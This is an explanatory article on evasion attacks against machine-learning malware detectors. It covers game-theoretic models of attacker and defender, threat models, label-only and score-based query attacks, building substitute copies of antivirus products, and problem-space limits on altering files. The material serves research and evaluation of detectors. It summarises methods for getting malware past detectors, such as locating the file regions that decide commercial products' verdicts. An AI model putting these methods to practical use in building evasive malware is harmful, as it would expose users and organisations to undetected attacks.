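# Modelling attackers and defenders in malware evasion: games, threat models and the validity of results

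## Malware detectors, evasion attacks and the terms of a game

Malware is software written to do harm, such as stealing passwords or encrypting a victim's files for ransom. Malware detectors, such as antivirus products, inspect files and block those they classify as malicious. Older detectors relied mainly on signatures, which are patterns taken from malicious files that analysts had already seen. Many now also use a machine learning model, trained on large numbers of malicious and benign files, to estimate whether a new file is malicious. Malware writers have reason to alter their files until such a detector lets them through, and security researchers imitate them to test how well a detector resists such changes. Researchers can use game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose outcomes depend on what someone else decides, to describe both attacker and defender.

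### From file to verdict

A learned detector classifies a file z in three steps. First, software measures the file and records the measurements as a list of numbers φ(z), called the features. The trained model then converts this list into a score s(φ(z)), which is higher for files that resemble the malware in the training data. Finally, the detector flags the file as malicious if the score is above a threshold τ.

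*EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) provides a dataset of 3.2 million files and baseline detectors of this kind. Its software turns a Windows program into 2,568 numbers that record features such as the file's size, the frequency of each byte value, the header entries and the text strings. A model made of many small decision trees uses these numbers to produce the score. The model was trained on files from 52 weeks and tested on files from the next 12, where it caught 94.48% of the malware at a false positive rate of 1% (one benign file flagged in every hundred).

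Moving τ trades one kind of error for the other. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (Košťál and Jureček, 2026) repeats figures from the makers of the original EMBER detector, which caught more than 98.2% of malware at a false positive rate under 1% and more than 92.99% at a rate under 0.1%. The lower false positive rate can be worth the loss of five points of detection because benign files on a network outnumber malicious ones by about 80 to 1, according to an estimate cited in *Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints* (Nguyen, Raff and colleagues, 2021). Among 8,000 benign files and 100 malicious ones, a detector at the first setting catches about 98 of the malicious files and raises about 80 false alarms, while at the second it catches about 93 and raises about 8.

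Someone has to deal with each false alarm. *Getting Passive Aggressive About False Positives* (2020) describes security staff with far more alerts than they can handle, and Raff and Nicholas (2020), in *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification*, note that home users expect their legitimate programs to keep working. There is no agreed maximum false positive rate. In that survey, most of the work that stresses the problem achieves rates between 1% and 0.1%. Nguyen and colleagues want at most 0.1% in production and preferably 0.001% or less. *Transferable Cost-Aware Security Policy Implementation for Malware Detection Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses 5%, arguing that organisations set the rate by how many alerts their experts can check.

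Lowering the false positive rate requires raising τ, which also makes evasion easier because a malicious file's score has to fall less before the file passes. An evasion rate measured against a detector set to a 5% false positive rate is therefore not comparable with one measured at 0.1%.

Evaluators often choose the threshold τ that gives the desired false positive rate on the test files, then report the detection rate on those same files. Nguyen and colleagues object that nobody has the test files when a detector goes into service. They choose τ on separate validation data and then measure the false positive rate it produces. By their account, earlier detection rates could be wrong by 35% or more in relative terms. Both practices remain in use. *RS-Del* (2023), a paper on detectors with provable resistance to small edits, fixes the false positive rate at 0.5% on test data in one group of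 experiments and on validation data in another. The error matters most at very low false positive rates. The EMBER2024 test set contains 303,000 benign files, so a rate of 1% is estimated from about 3,000 false alarms and a rate of 0.001% from about three.

All these detectors are static, meaning they examine a file without running it, and most machine-learning research on malware is about static detectors. A behavioural detector runs the program, usually on an isolated machine, and takes its features from what the program does, such as which files it opens or which addresses it contacts. An attacker who has to keep the program working can change much of what a static detector measures, but far less of what a behavioural detector measures. A high evasion rate against a static model is therefore weak evidence that the attack would evade a product that also monitors running programs.

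### Evasion and poisoning

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes a malicious file after the detector has been trained, so that the detector classifies it as benign. The attacker starts with a file z that scores above τ and looks for a file z′ that does the same harm but scores τ or below, while the detector stays unchanged. In a poisoning attack, the attacker interferes with training, for instance by adding files with false labels to the training data, which makes the detector worse. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) also place poisoning in the training stage and evasion in the deployment stage in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST.

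Poisoning and evasion are easy to mix up because researchers often report the effect of poisoning as an evasion rate. Košťál and Jureček added altered malware with false labels to a training set, where it made up 0.5% of the data. The evasion rate against the retrained classifier rose from 26.1% to 92.8%. The higher rate is for an attacker who can write to the training set, which is not possible in a pure evasion model.

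In practice, evasion can lead to poisoned training data. Joyce and colleagues label a file benign if none of the roughly 70 antivirus products on the scanning service VirusTotal detects it in a rescan at least 30 days after its first submission. Malware that stayed hidden for that long would enter the training data as a benign example, even if nobody had planned a poisoning attack.

### The five parts of a threat model

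A threat model is a statement of the evaluator's assumptions about the attacker's goal, knowledge, feedback, permitted changes and costs. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by goals, capabilities and knowledge, and they count feedback and permitted changes as capabilities. The element of costs comes from the game-theoretic literature.

Suppose an attacker has a Windows program that steals passwords, and a company screens its incoming mail with a static detector. The attacker wants to alter the program so that the detector classifies it as benign. The attacker knows that the detector applies decision trees to EMBER-style features, but has neither its parameters nor its training data. For each file submitted, the attacker sees only the label "malicious" or "benign", which is binary black-box access. The attacker may make any change that leaves the program able to load, run and send the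 passwords back. Each query (one submission of a file to the detector) takes time and may give the attacker away, so the attacker stops after 200.

If the attacker gets 30 of 100 such programs past the detector, that 30% depends on all five assumptions. It would probably rise if the attacker could see scores or make 20,000 queries. It would fall if the evaluator had been counting altered files that no longer run and then excluded them.

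### Players, payoffs and equilibrium

A threat model describes the attacker, and a game also includes the defender. Each of these players has strategies, which are the choices open to it, and each combination of strategies gives each player a payoff. In the table below, which uses invented numbers, the defender chooses a detection threshold and the attacker chooses whether to alter a malicious file. The low threshold catches both versions of the file, and the high one catches only the original. Malware that gets through subtracts 10 from the defender's payoff and adds 10 to the attacker's. Altering the file subtracts 2 from the attacker's payoff, and the extra false alarms at the low threshold subtract 3 from the defender's. Each cell lists the defender's payoff first.

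| | File unaltered | File altered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High threshold | 0, 0 | −10, 8 |
| Low threshold | −3, 0 | −3, −2 |

A best response is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other player does. The attacker's best response to the high threshold is to alter the file, for a payoff of 8 instead of 0. The defender's best response to altered files is the low threshold. Altering the file is then wasted effort, so the attacker stops, and the defender does better by going back to the high threshold.

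A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. No single cell of the table is an equilibrium, but there is one in mixed strategies, where each player chooses at random with set probabilities. The defender uses the low threshold 80% of the time and the attacker alters 30% of the files. Each player then does equally well with either option, so neither has a reason to change. On average, the defender loses 3 and the attacker earns nothing.

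In a zero-sum game, one side gains exactly what the other loses. This game is nonzero-sum because false alarms hurt the defender without helping the attacker. Without false alarms and the attacker's penalty for altering malware, the game would be zero-sum, but then the low threshold would never be worse for the defender. By the same reasoning, the ideal detector would flag every file. A model of malware detection must therefore account for false alarms, either in the defender's payoff or as a limit on the detectors the defender may choose.

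In a Stackelberg game, one player commits first, and the other sees the choice and responds. A vendor is in a similar position when it releases a detector that attackers can then study, and a later family of models, Stackelberg prediction games, builds on this similarity. Suppose the defender in the table commits to the low threshold 81% of the time and the attacker knows it. Altering a file then earns the attacker 8 − 10 × 0.81 = −0.1 on average, so the attacker leaves the files alone. Committing first, with nothing else changed, lowers the defender's average loss from 3 to 2.43.

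### Where the game came from

The idea of treating classification as a game goes back to Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, who tested it on spam. Their attacker may turn a malicious item x into A(x), pays W(x, A(x)) for the change, and receives a utility U<sub>A</sub> that depends on the label C(A(x)) that the classifier then assigns. The attacker's expected payoff is

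Σ P(x, y) [U<sub>A</sub>(C(A(x)), y) − W(x, A(x))],

where y is the true class and the sum runs over all items and classes. The classifier's payoff has the same form, with its own utilities for right and wrong labels and with the cost of measuring features in place of W. It follows that an attacker looks for the cheapest change that gets an item past the filter, and makes it only if it costs less than success is worth.

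They could guarantee a Nash equilibrium only for a special case, in which each change either costs one unit or is impossible. In general, the number of strategies is doubly exponential in the number of features, so computing an equilibrium is infeasible. They instead limited each side to one move: the attacker responds to an ordinary filter, and the defender then adapts the filter to that attacker. They also assumed that each side knows all of the other's costs and utilities.

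In a test on 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones, the ordinary filter missed 94 spam messages before any tampering. It missed all 481 once the attacker could add up to 20 words to each message. A filter redesigned to counter this attack missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. When the attacker replaced words with synonyms instead, the ordinary filter missed 408 spam messages and the redesigned filter missed 164. These gains are large, but the redesigned filter was built with exact knowledge of the attacker's strategy.

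Dalvi and colleagues also ran the game over repeated rounds. In the version where the attacker adds words, the two sides never reached an equilibrium, and the filter's payoff swung between two values. Innocent-looking words that the attacker added in one round appeared in so much spam that the next filter counted them against a message. The attacker then dropped them, so they no longer appeared in spam when the filter was next updated, and they became useful again. Kantarcioglu, Xi and Clifton, in *A Game Theoretical Framework for Adversarial Learning*, describe the same alternation between an adversary who adapts to the current classifier and a data miner who then updates it.

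Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, rejected the assumption of perfect knowledge as unrealistic. Their attacker starts with one item that the classifier flags and one that it passes, and can submit further items but learns only whether each is flagged. The attacker also has an ideal item, such as the email that sells best, and every departure from it adds to a cost. For linear classifiers, which compare a weighted sum of features with a threshold, the attacker can find an item that passes at close to the minimum cost, using a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. With continuous features, the attacker can get as close to the minimum as desired. With yes-or-no features that all cost the same to change, the attacker can get within twice the minimum, even though working out whether a given feature matters at all can be computationally intractable.

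A polynomial number of queries can still be large. In Lowd and Meek's tests against a naive Bayes spam filter (a simple linear classifier), the median attack took 261,000 queries when the attacker could choose from 23,000 words, and 25,000 when the list held only the 1,000 most common words. More than half of the attacks ended within 17% of the minimum cost. These figures exclude runs in which the attacker never found a first feature to work with, which made up 16.3% of runs against this filter and 27.6% against the other filter they tested. Lowd and Meek designed their method to be easy to analyse and said that a practical attacker could manage with far fewer queries. Vassilev and colleagues now put the typical number below 1,000, though for classifiers in general, not malware detectors specifically.

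### What an evaluator has to decide, in order

The evaluator first specifies the attacker's access to the detector, because this determines which attacks are possible. The attacker may know the detector's parameters, see its scores, or receive only a verdict. The evaluator then specifies which changes the attacker may make. The spam papers are a poor guide here, since adding a word to an email changes a feature directly and leaves the email readable, while a list of features that scores as benign may not correspond to any working program. Lowd and Meek themselves called their assumption that the attacker could construct any item an idealisation.

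The evaluator next specifies the payoffs and the order of moves. If the defender can retrain after seeing the attack, a result for a fixed detector covers only one round. The evaluator then has to decide how to compute the attacker's best response. Exact answers are rare, and an approximate search can miss an evasive file that exists.

The next step is a test on real systems, which can give very different results from a research model. Košťál and Jureček cite a comparison of two automated attack generators, GAMMA and MalwareTotal, by MalwareTotal's developers. GAMMA evaded the EMBER detector with 74.26% of files but evaded two commercial products with only 17.33% and 14.93%. MalwareTotal's evasion rate was above 92% against all three.

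The last decision is what to report, starting with which files to count in the denominator of the evasion rate. In Košťál and Jureček's collection, 98.35% of the altered files in the set sorted by malware family evade the EMBER detector. But the detector had flagged only 42.1% of the source files for that set, so more than half would have evaded it unaltered.

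## What the attacker knows: full access, scores or a yes-or-no answer

An attacker's access to a detector varies in how much each answer reveals and how many answers the attacker can get. The table below sorts access by how much each answer reveals.

| Access | What the attacker learns | Where it occurs | What a success proves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White-box | The parameters, and so the effect of any change on the score | A published model, or one that someone has leaked or extracted from a product | An evasive file exists |
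| Score | The detector's confidence in each submitted file | A cloud scanner that returns a confidence value | An attacker can find an evasive file with that many scores |
| Binary black-box | "Malicious" or "benign" for each submitted file | An installed antivirus product, or a mail filter on a remote server | Hiding the score does not stop an attacker with that many queries |
| No queries | Nothing about the submitted file | A target that the attacker can reach only once | The weakness is predictable without feedback |

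With white-box access, the attacker has the detector's parameters. If the model is a neural network, the attacker can use them to calculate how much a small change in each feature would move the score. This doesn't work for decision trees like those in the EMBER detectors, because their score changes in jumps, but the attacker can still read from the trees which feature values lead to a low score. A successful white-box attack doesn't show whether an attacker without the parameters would have found the same file. A failed one is stronger evidence of a robust detector than a failed attack that sees only yes-or-no answers, but it isn't proof, because white-box attacks sometimes do worse than black-box ones.

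With score access, the attacker submits files and sees the detector's numerical confidence. Suppose the threshold τ is 0.5 and three successive changes lower a file's score from 0.97 to 0.91, then 0.72, then 0.55. The attacker knows that every change helped and that the last version is close to passing. An attacker with binary black-box access would see "malicious" all three times.

An attacker who sees only a detector's labels may be able to collect many of them or only a few. Someone who installs an antivirus product can scan files in private for as long as the licence lasts. A mail provider's filter runs on a server that the attacker cannot inspect, so each test means sending a message to an account the attacker controls, and the provider sees every attempt. Specifying "labels only" in an evaluation does not distinguish between these two attackers.

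### Searching with labels alone

A label carries at most one bit of information, enough to choose between two equally likely possibilities, so an attacker can distinguish at most 2<sup>n</sup> cases after n labels. Most labels carry less than a bit. If only 1% of altered files pass, the label is nearly always "malicious", and a query yields about 0.08 bits on average.

Yes-or-no answers are most useful when the attacker has only one quantity to adjust. If that quantity runs from 0, where the detector flags the file, to 1, where the file passes, and the verdict changes only once in between, the attacker can test the midpoint, keep the half that contains the change and repeat. Ten queries locate the change to within 1/1,024 of the range, whereas testing every step in turn could take about a thousand.

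This method needs a version that already passes the detector. If that version still works as malware, the attacker has succeeded, and halving the distance to the original only makes the alteration smaller. If the version is broken, the attacker needs a point between it and the original that both passes and works, and there may be none.

Real files also vary in many dimensions. Thirty independent yes-or-no changes give over a billion combinations, and the order of the changes can matter too. There is usually no smooth path between two files, because a file halfway between two programs is rarely a valid program. One small edit may leave every feature unchanged, and the next may stop the file from loading.

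Dang, Huang and Chang (2017), in *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark*, showed how to get a graded signal from accept-or-reject labels. Their attacker wants to email a malicious PDF past a filter it knows nothing about, and has a tool that alters PDFs at random and a sandbox that checks whether a file still does harm. The attacker starts from a flagged file and makes a series of random changes. Let r be the number of changes until the filter accepts the file, and m the number until the file stops being malicious. If r − m is negative, the attack has succeeded, because the filter accepted the file while it was still harmful. If r is 6 and m is 4, the attack has failed by two changes, and that file is a better place to continue from than one that fails by twenty. Dang and colleagues assume that once the filter accepts a file, or the file stops being malicious, further changes do not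 reverse this, so the attacker can find r and m by binary search.

The attack by Dang and colleagues evaded two research detectors, PDFrate and Hidost, with all 500 malicious PDFs in the test. Against Hidost it took about 5 minutes per file on average, compared with 6.7 hours for plain random search. Most successful evasions still took hundreds of queries to the detector. Dang and colleagues then made the detectors stricter and capped the attack at 2,500 queries per file. At the strictest settings, the evasion rate fell to 35% against PDFrate and 62% against Hidost.

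An earlier attack that used the detectors' scores managed only 26% and 50% under the same cap. The comparison shows that hiding the score had not made these detectors safe, although the earlier attack's designers had suggested that it would be enough. It is not evidence that labels are better than scores, however. Dang and colleagues suspect that their attack did better because it also learned from the sandbox, while the earlier attack relied mainly on the score. They had also switched off the earlier attack's ability to reuse a series of changes that had worked on another file.

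### The price of a query

Suppose the defender has a 1% chance of blocking the attacker at each query, independently of the other queries. The attacker's chance of getting through n queries unblocked is then 0.99<sup>n</sup>, which is 85% for 16 queries, 37% for 100, 13% for 200 and under 1% for 500. An attack that needs hundreds of queries is therefore a serious threat to a product the attacker has installed, but a much smaller one to a server that watches for probing.

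An attacker's chance of success depends on the distribution of query counts as well as their average. If the defender has a 1% chance of blocking the attacker at each query, an attack that always takes exactly 500 queries succeeds less than 1% of the time. An attack with a 1-in-500 chance of success at each query also takes 500 queries on average, but it sometimes succeeds early. Its chance of succeeding before it is blocked is roughly 0.002 / (0.002 + 0.01), or about one in six. Evaluators who want others to be able to estimate an attack's chance of success should therefore publish the distribution of its query counts as well as the mean.

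Assuming that queries are independent favours the attacker. The files sent during one attack resemble each other, as Dang and colleagues point out, so a detector that stores past submissions could recognise the series and block it with growing confidence. The attacker can respond by spreading the queries over many accounts or machines, but these cost money.

Sandbox tests also take time, about 45 seconds each in the experiments by Dang and colleagues. They suggest measuring the attacker's total effort as N<sub>d</sub> + 0.5N<sub>t</sub> + 0.01N<sub>m</sub>, where N<sub>d</sub> is the number of detector queries, N<sub>t</sub> the number of sandbox tests and N<sub>m</sub> the number of alterations. The weights are only an example. Against an installed product, sandbox tests could easily take more effort than detector queries.

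### Scores and labels on the same budget

*Query-Efficient Black-Box Attack Against Sequence-Based Malware Classifiers* (Rosenberg, Elovici and colleagues, 2018) gives the clearest comparison of scores and labels. The researchers considered a cloud scanner that charges for each query and may stop answering a customer who sends too many. They attacked behavioural classifiers that use the sequence of system functions a program calls. They could find no commercial product of this kind to test, so they trained their own classifiers on 500,000 files.

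The attacks insert extra calls that do not affect what the malware does. The attacker either picks the calls at random or takes them from a model trained to imitate benign programs. The table gives the share of detected malware that then evaded a recurrent neural network, a model designed for sequences.

| What the attacker sees and adds | 100 queries | 200 queries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scores, benign-looking calls | 84.77% | 97.53% |
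| Labels, benign-looking calls | 82.21% | 87.96% |
| Scores, random calls | 69.28% | 79.71% |
| Labels, random calls | 39.49% | 42.25% |

An attacker who sees only labels and uses random calls succeeds 42% of the time with 200 queries. Knowing what benign programs do raises that rate to 88%, more than seeing scores does (80%). An evaluator therefore has to state the attacker's background knowledge separately from the feedback. The search method also matters, since an attack borrowed from image recognition reached only 16.46% with 200 queries despite having both scores and benign-looking calls.

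It is uncertain how much an attacker's success rate falls when the detector returns only labels instead of scores. A preprint put the overall success rates at about 98% with scores and 88% with labels. The published version, by Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2020), again gives about 98% with scores but only 64% with labels. The drop is about 10 percentage points in the preprint and 34 in the published version, where most attacks still succeeded without scores.

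More recent attacks on static detectors have higher reported success rates using labels alone. In *MiniMal* (2025), the attacker tries to turn as many malicious files as possible into working files that the detector classifies as benign, while altering each file by no more than a fixed proportion r and sending no more than Q queries. The method starts with a heavily altered version that evades detection, then uses halving and a second search procedure to remove alterations that the evasion does not need. It succeeded with 99.96%, 98.56% and 99.62% of files against three machine-learning detectors, with average alterations of 32% to 39%. The altered files kept their function when run in a sandbox.

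A success rate near 99% describes a very different attacker if Q is 100 than if Q is 100,000. *MiniMal* also records which changes worked on earlier files and favours them on later ones, so queries made on one file make the next one easier. A rate averaged over a long run therefore reflects plenty of practice against the same detector, and an attacker with a single file would probably do worse.

### Copying the detector

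An attacker can also use labels to train a substitute, a model that imitates the target. In a transfer attack, the attacker uses full access to the substitute's parameters and scores to find a file that evades it, then tries that file on the real detector. The attacker makes most of the queries at the start, to train the substitute. In the preprint by Rosenberg and colleagues, 99.99% of files evaded the neural network in an attack of this kind, but building the substitute took about 2,258 queries, compared with an average of 143 per file for their own label-only attack. The substitute needs fewer queries in total once the attacker has 16 files to disguise, which Rosenberg and colleagues consider unrealistic because an attacker usually has only one.

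*The Power of MEME* (Rigaki and Garcia, 2023) combines copying the target model with evading it, under an explicit threat model in which the target returns only a label. The attacker collects labels from the target, trains a substitute on them, practises evading the substitute, and then queries the target for more labels. An evaluator has to count queries to the target and to the substitute separately, because only queries to the target can cost money or expose the attacker.

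An attacker who sees only labels can still find out which parts of a file an antivirus product's verdict depends on. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Black Box*, tested this on 11 products, ten of them commercial. They ran the products locally, used only the static scan, saw only labels and had no limit on queries. For each malicious file, they looked for the positions that affected the verdict by masking part of the file and checking whether the product still flagged it. A file of 1 MB has about a million positions, and halving the search range twenty times can narrow these down to one. They needed 19.2 queries per position and 66.5 per file. Halving worked well because most verdicts depended on few positions, fewer than 20 in 93.26% of files. One of the products is open-source, so the inferred positions could be checked against its signatures. Where those signatures could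 be matched to places in a file, the inferred positions overlapped with those places 97.39% of the time.

Yang and colleagues then trained a substitute for each product to predict both the verdict on a file and the regions that decided it. The substitute matched the product's verdict on 97.43% of test files. Two substitutes of a type that Rigaki and Garcia developed earlier, trained on labels without the positions of those regions, matched it on 94.67% and 94.50%.

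Agreement did not reliably predict evasion. Two general-purpose attacks, GAMMA and MalGuise, used the new substitute's labels to guide their changes, but their altered files evaded the real products only 9.43% and 20.87% of the time, even though the substitute was right about 97% of ordinary files. Changes aimed at the regions that the substitute had marked as decisive succeeded 83.78% of the time, with averages for individual products between 75% and 92%. A high agreement rate therefore doesn't show that a substitute can stand in for the target in an evasion test, because the substitute can still be wrong about what would change the target's verdict.

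The 83.78% needs some qualification. Yang and colleagues used a separate set of 48 altered files to check whether the files still worked, and 44 did. They focused on files with fewer than 20 decisive positions, which they acknowledge may favour simpler detection rules. They also left out behavioural monitoring and cloud analysis.

The number of queries needed to build the copy is also easy to underestimate. The average of 66.5 queries is for labelling one training file, not for evading a product once, so labelling the 100,478 malicious files in the training set takes about 6.7 million queries for each product. An attacker with a 1% chance of being blocked at each query would almost never get through the first thousand. On a local copy, the same work took about two seconds per file.

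A copy like this stays useful for some time. Yang and colleagues retested seven of the products after seven months of updates. Average agreement had fallen only from 97.53% to 95.94%, and the evasion rate of files altered at the start had dropped by about 7 points. An attacker could also use the copied knowledge to make a product unusable. When the researchers inserted predicted regions into benign programs, nine of the 11 products raised false alarms, on 81.33% of the programs on average.

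### Attacks without any queries

*Attacking the First-Principle* (Sauger, Marion and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who gets no feedback. It tests eight binary function classifiers, which compare pieces of compiled code and predict whether they are versions of the same function. Analysts can use such tools to recognise known malicious or vulnerable code inside a larger program. The attacker does not know the classifier's features, training data or algorithm, and cannot submit anything to it. The attack rewrites a function so that its structure and mix of instructions resemble those of a chosen harmless function, without changing what the original does.

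Sauger and colleagues count a success only if the classifier matches the rewritten function with the harmless one and no longer matches it with the original. By this standard, about 40% of some 10,000 rewritten functions succeeded on average, from 25% against the most resistant classifier to 74% against the weakest. The rate rises above 50% if it includes functions that the classifier matched with neither. Before rewriting, most of the classifiers made almost no mistakes. A standard tool for disguising code could hide the original function but almost never made it pass for the harmless one.

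An attacker who makes no queries can still know a great deal. This one needs the source code of both functions, the ability to recompile them and a way to place the result inside a program that the victim will accept, as in an attack on a software supplier. The rewritten functions also made no system calls, which malware generally relies on to do harm. The classifiers judge single functions, so the 40% is not an evasion rate for whole-file malware detectors. But it is evidence that hiding scores and limiting queries may not stop attackers, because the classifiers' mistakes were predictable enough from general knowledge of code that the attack needed no answers from them.

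### Feedback as the defender's move

The vendor can limit an attacker's access by deciding whether to show a score, how many queries to answer and how quickly to answer them. *The Malware Author Testing Challenge*, by Moni, Salahudeen and Somayaji, models this decision as a game. A vendor has to sell its product widely and cannot tell attackers from customers, so it gives attackers a free way to test their malware. The vendor can make these tests less reliable by giving each machine only part of its protection, but this also protects customers less well.

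In the model, the vendor knows a set of exploits, which are methods of attack, and gives each machine a random share c of them to detect. The attacker writes a program that uses a random exploit and tests it on a local copy of the product. If the copy detects the program, the attacker discards it, and otherwise releases it against a customer whose machine has its own random share. The vendor's payoff is

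U(c) = u<sub>z</sub>ω + u<sub>r</sub>c + u<sub>c</sub>c(1 − c) + u<sub>s</sub>(1 − c)².

The first term covers exploits unknown to the vendor, where ω is their number relative to the known ones. The other terms cover programs that use known exploits. The attacker's own copy detects a share c of these programs, and the vendor's payoff for each is u<sub>r</sub>. A share c(1 − c) passes the attacker's test but is detected on the customer's machine, for a payoff of u<sub>c</sub> each. The remaining (1 − c)² evades detection on both, for a negative payoff of u<sub>s</sub> each.

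Setting the derivative to zero gives the best coverage:

c = (u<sub>c</sub> + u<sub>r</sub> − 2u<sub>s</sub>) / (2(u<sub>c</sub> − u<sub>s</sub>)).

Moni and colleagues illustrate this with ω = 0.1, u<sub>z</sub> = −10, u<sub>r</sub> = 0.05, u<sub>c</sub> = 1 and u<sub>s</sub> = −3. The best coverage is then 141/160, or about 88%. With full coverage, any program that passes the attacker's test will also pass on the customer's machine. At 88%, about 10.5% of programs with known exploits pass the test but get caught on the customer's machine, while 1.4% get past both. The vendor's payoff improves only slightly, from −0.95 to −0.89.

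The result depends on u<sub>c</sub> being larger than u<sub>r</sub>, which means the vendor would rather catch malware on a customer's machine than have the attacker give up beforehand. Many customers would rather the attacker gave up. If u<sub>r</sub> is at least as large as u<sub>c</sub>, full coverage is best.

The exact figure is also sensitive to the model's assumptions. The formula treats a discarded program as the end of the game, although the model assumes that the attacker can easily write another. If the attacker keeps going until a program passes the local test, the best coverage under the same payoffs is about 58%. An attacker could also test on two copies of the product. If each detects a random 88% of known exploits, the two together detect 98.6%, and the vendor loses most of its advantage. The model also includes only attackers who test first. Real customers face old malware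 that nobody is testing any more, and withholding protection only leaves them more exposed to it. Moni and colleagues call their results preliminary, and the 88% is best read as an illustration of the trade-off.

They discuss timing only in words. If a product reported its detections once a month, an attacker would have to wait a month for each test result, but malware could also run unhindered on a customer's machine for that month. They suggest randomly timed full scans as one compromise. Any such scheme would also force honest evaluators to repeat a laboratory test over a long period instead of running it once.

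Yang and colleagues suggest other ways to make the feedback less useful to an attacker. A vendor could give misleading answers to files that look like probes, switch at random between independent sets of detection patterns, or update the patterns more often. They did not test these measures, and they warn that some could reduce accuracy or slow the product down. A fair test would have to tell the attacker about the measure and allow time to adapt to it.

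### Which attacker to assume

*MiniMal* argues for assuming that the attacker sees only labels, because attackers typically upload a file and get back a verdict, and white-box and score attacks are hard to carry out in practice. Rosenberg and colleagues also consider an outside attacker unlikely to have access to scores. On this view, a white-box evasion rate exaggerates the danger. Lowd and Meek had a similar objection to the work of Dalvi and colleagues, which they thought gave the players too much knowledge.

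The case for assuming full knowledge resembles the cryptographic principle that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A detector has no key that its owner can replace after a leak. Its model may be on millions of customers' machines, former employees may know how it works, and outsiders can use its labels to build a copy.

The evidence supports the last of these points only for products that attackers can run themselves. Yang and colleagues recovered decisive details of 11 products without any leak, but they needed millions of free queries per product. Even then, a substitute with 97% agreement did little to help attacks that used only its labels. Labels can bring an outsider closer to full knowledge, but an evaluator should not treat label access as equivalent to it.

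Most outsiders see only a detector's labels, but that does not make them weak attackers. With enough queries, label-only attacks evaded PDFrate and Hidost with every file, and the three targets in *MiniMal* with more than 98% of files. The main constraint on the attacker in these tests was the number of queries. A study that limits the attacker to labels but sets no limit on queries therefore assumes a strong attacker.

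How much access to assume depends on where the detector runs and what the evaluation is for. A vendor choosing between two designs should include a white-box test, because a luckier or more patient attacker may later find any evasive file that exists today. If attackers can install the product, the realistic minimum is to assume they can get unlimited labels. For a filter that runs only on a server, a cap on queries is reasonable if the evaluator also tries transfer attacks and attacks without queries, which the cap does not prevent.

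A cap on the attacker's queries can easily mislead. In the earlier example of a company that screens its mail with a static detector, the attacker stopped after 200 queries for fear of discovery. That limit may be fair if the company built the detector itself and keeps it on its own server. But if the company bought the detector from a vendor that sells to anyone, the attacker can buy it too, test as many files as needed on their own machine, and send the company only the one that passed.

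## What the attacker can change in a malicious file

An attacker who can test any number of files still has to build working ones. In many experiments, researchers skip this step and change only the feature vector, the list of numbers that the classifier receives. This is fast and lets them use standard optimisation methods. The feature space is the set of all possible feature vectors, and the problem space is the set of real files, which must still load, run and do what their author intended. Every file has a feature vector, but some vectors match no file, and others match only files that no longer do any harm.

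*Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a feature vector for a PDF with one more object than the original but a smaller size. Adding an object and changing nothing else makes a PDF larger, so there may be no such file. The attacker also cannot simply work backwards from a promising vector, because the feature mapping φ discards most of the file, and many files or none may match a given combination of values.

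### An example with three features

Suppose a detector uses three yes-or-no features. The first, x<sub>1</sub>, records whether a program can connect to the network, which the attacker's malware must do to send stolen passwords. The second, x<sub>2</sub>, records whether it contains a certain software library, and the third, x<sub>3</sub>, whether it contains a component that always comes with that library. The attacker can add the library and the component together, but can't add either one alone. The score is 0.3 + 0.3x<sub>1</sub> − 0.2x<sub>2</sub> + 0.3x<sub>3</sub>, and the detector flags any file that scores above 0.5.

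| x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub>, x<sub>3</sub> | Score | Verdict | Can working malware have this vector? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.6 | Malicious | Yes, the original file |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.4 | Benign | No |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0.9 | Malicious | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.7 | Malicious | Yes |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.3 | Benign | No |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.1 | Benign | No |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.6 | Malicious | No |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0.4 | Benign | No |

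There are seven ways to change the original vector, and four of them get past the detector. If the attacker must keep the network connection, three of the seven remain. If the other two features can also only be changed together, one remains, and the detector flags it. In a feature-space evaluation, changing a single feature would be enough to evade this detector, but an attacker who must meet both constraints could not evade it. If the weight on x<sub>3</sub> were 0.05 instead of 0.3, the one remaining change would score 0.45 and get past the detector.

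### The attacker's problem as an optimisation

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) describes the attacker's limits with four sets. The set 𝒯 contains the available transformations, which might include adding code but not removing it. Υ contains tests of whether the altered file still behaves as it should. Π contains plausibility checks, meaning checks of whether the file would look genuine to a person inspecting it. Λ contains the preprocessing steps a defender might apply before classification, such as deleting code that can never run.

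Let z be the original file and T a sequence of transformations, so that T(z) is the altered file. For a detector with score s, the attacker's problem is to

minimise s(φ(T(z))) over all T in 𝒯, subject to

- u(T(z)) = u(z) for every test u in Υ,
- π(T(z)) = 1 for every check π in Π,
- A(T(z)) = T(z) for every preprocessing step A in Λ.

The first condition means that the original and altered files give the same result on every behavioural test. The second means that the altered file passes every plausibility check, and the third that preprocessing leaves it unchanged. The third is stricter than a real attacker needs, because a file that preprocessing alters slightly may still work and pass. The attack succeeds if the lowest score is at or below the threshold τ.

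*On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) defines the attacker's problem as finding the shortest sequence of transformations that produces a valid file with the desired verdict. Pierazzi and colleagues instead measure how benign the attacker can make a working file look.

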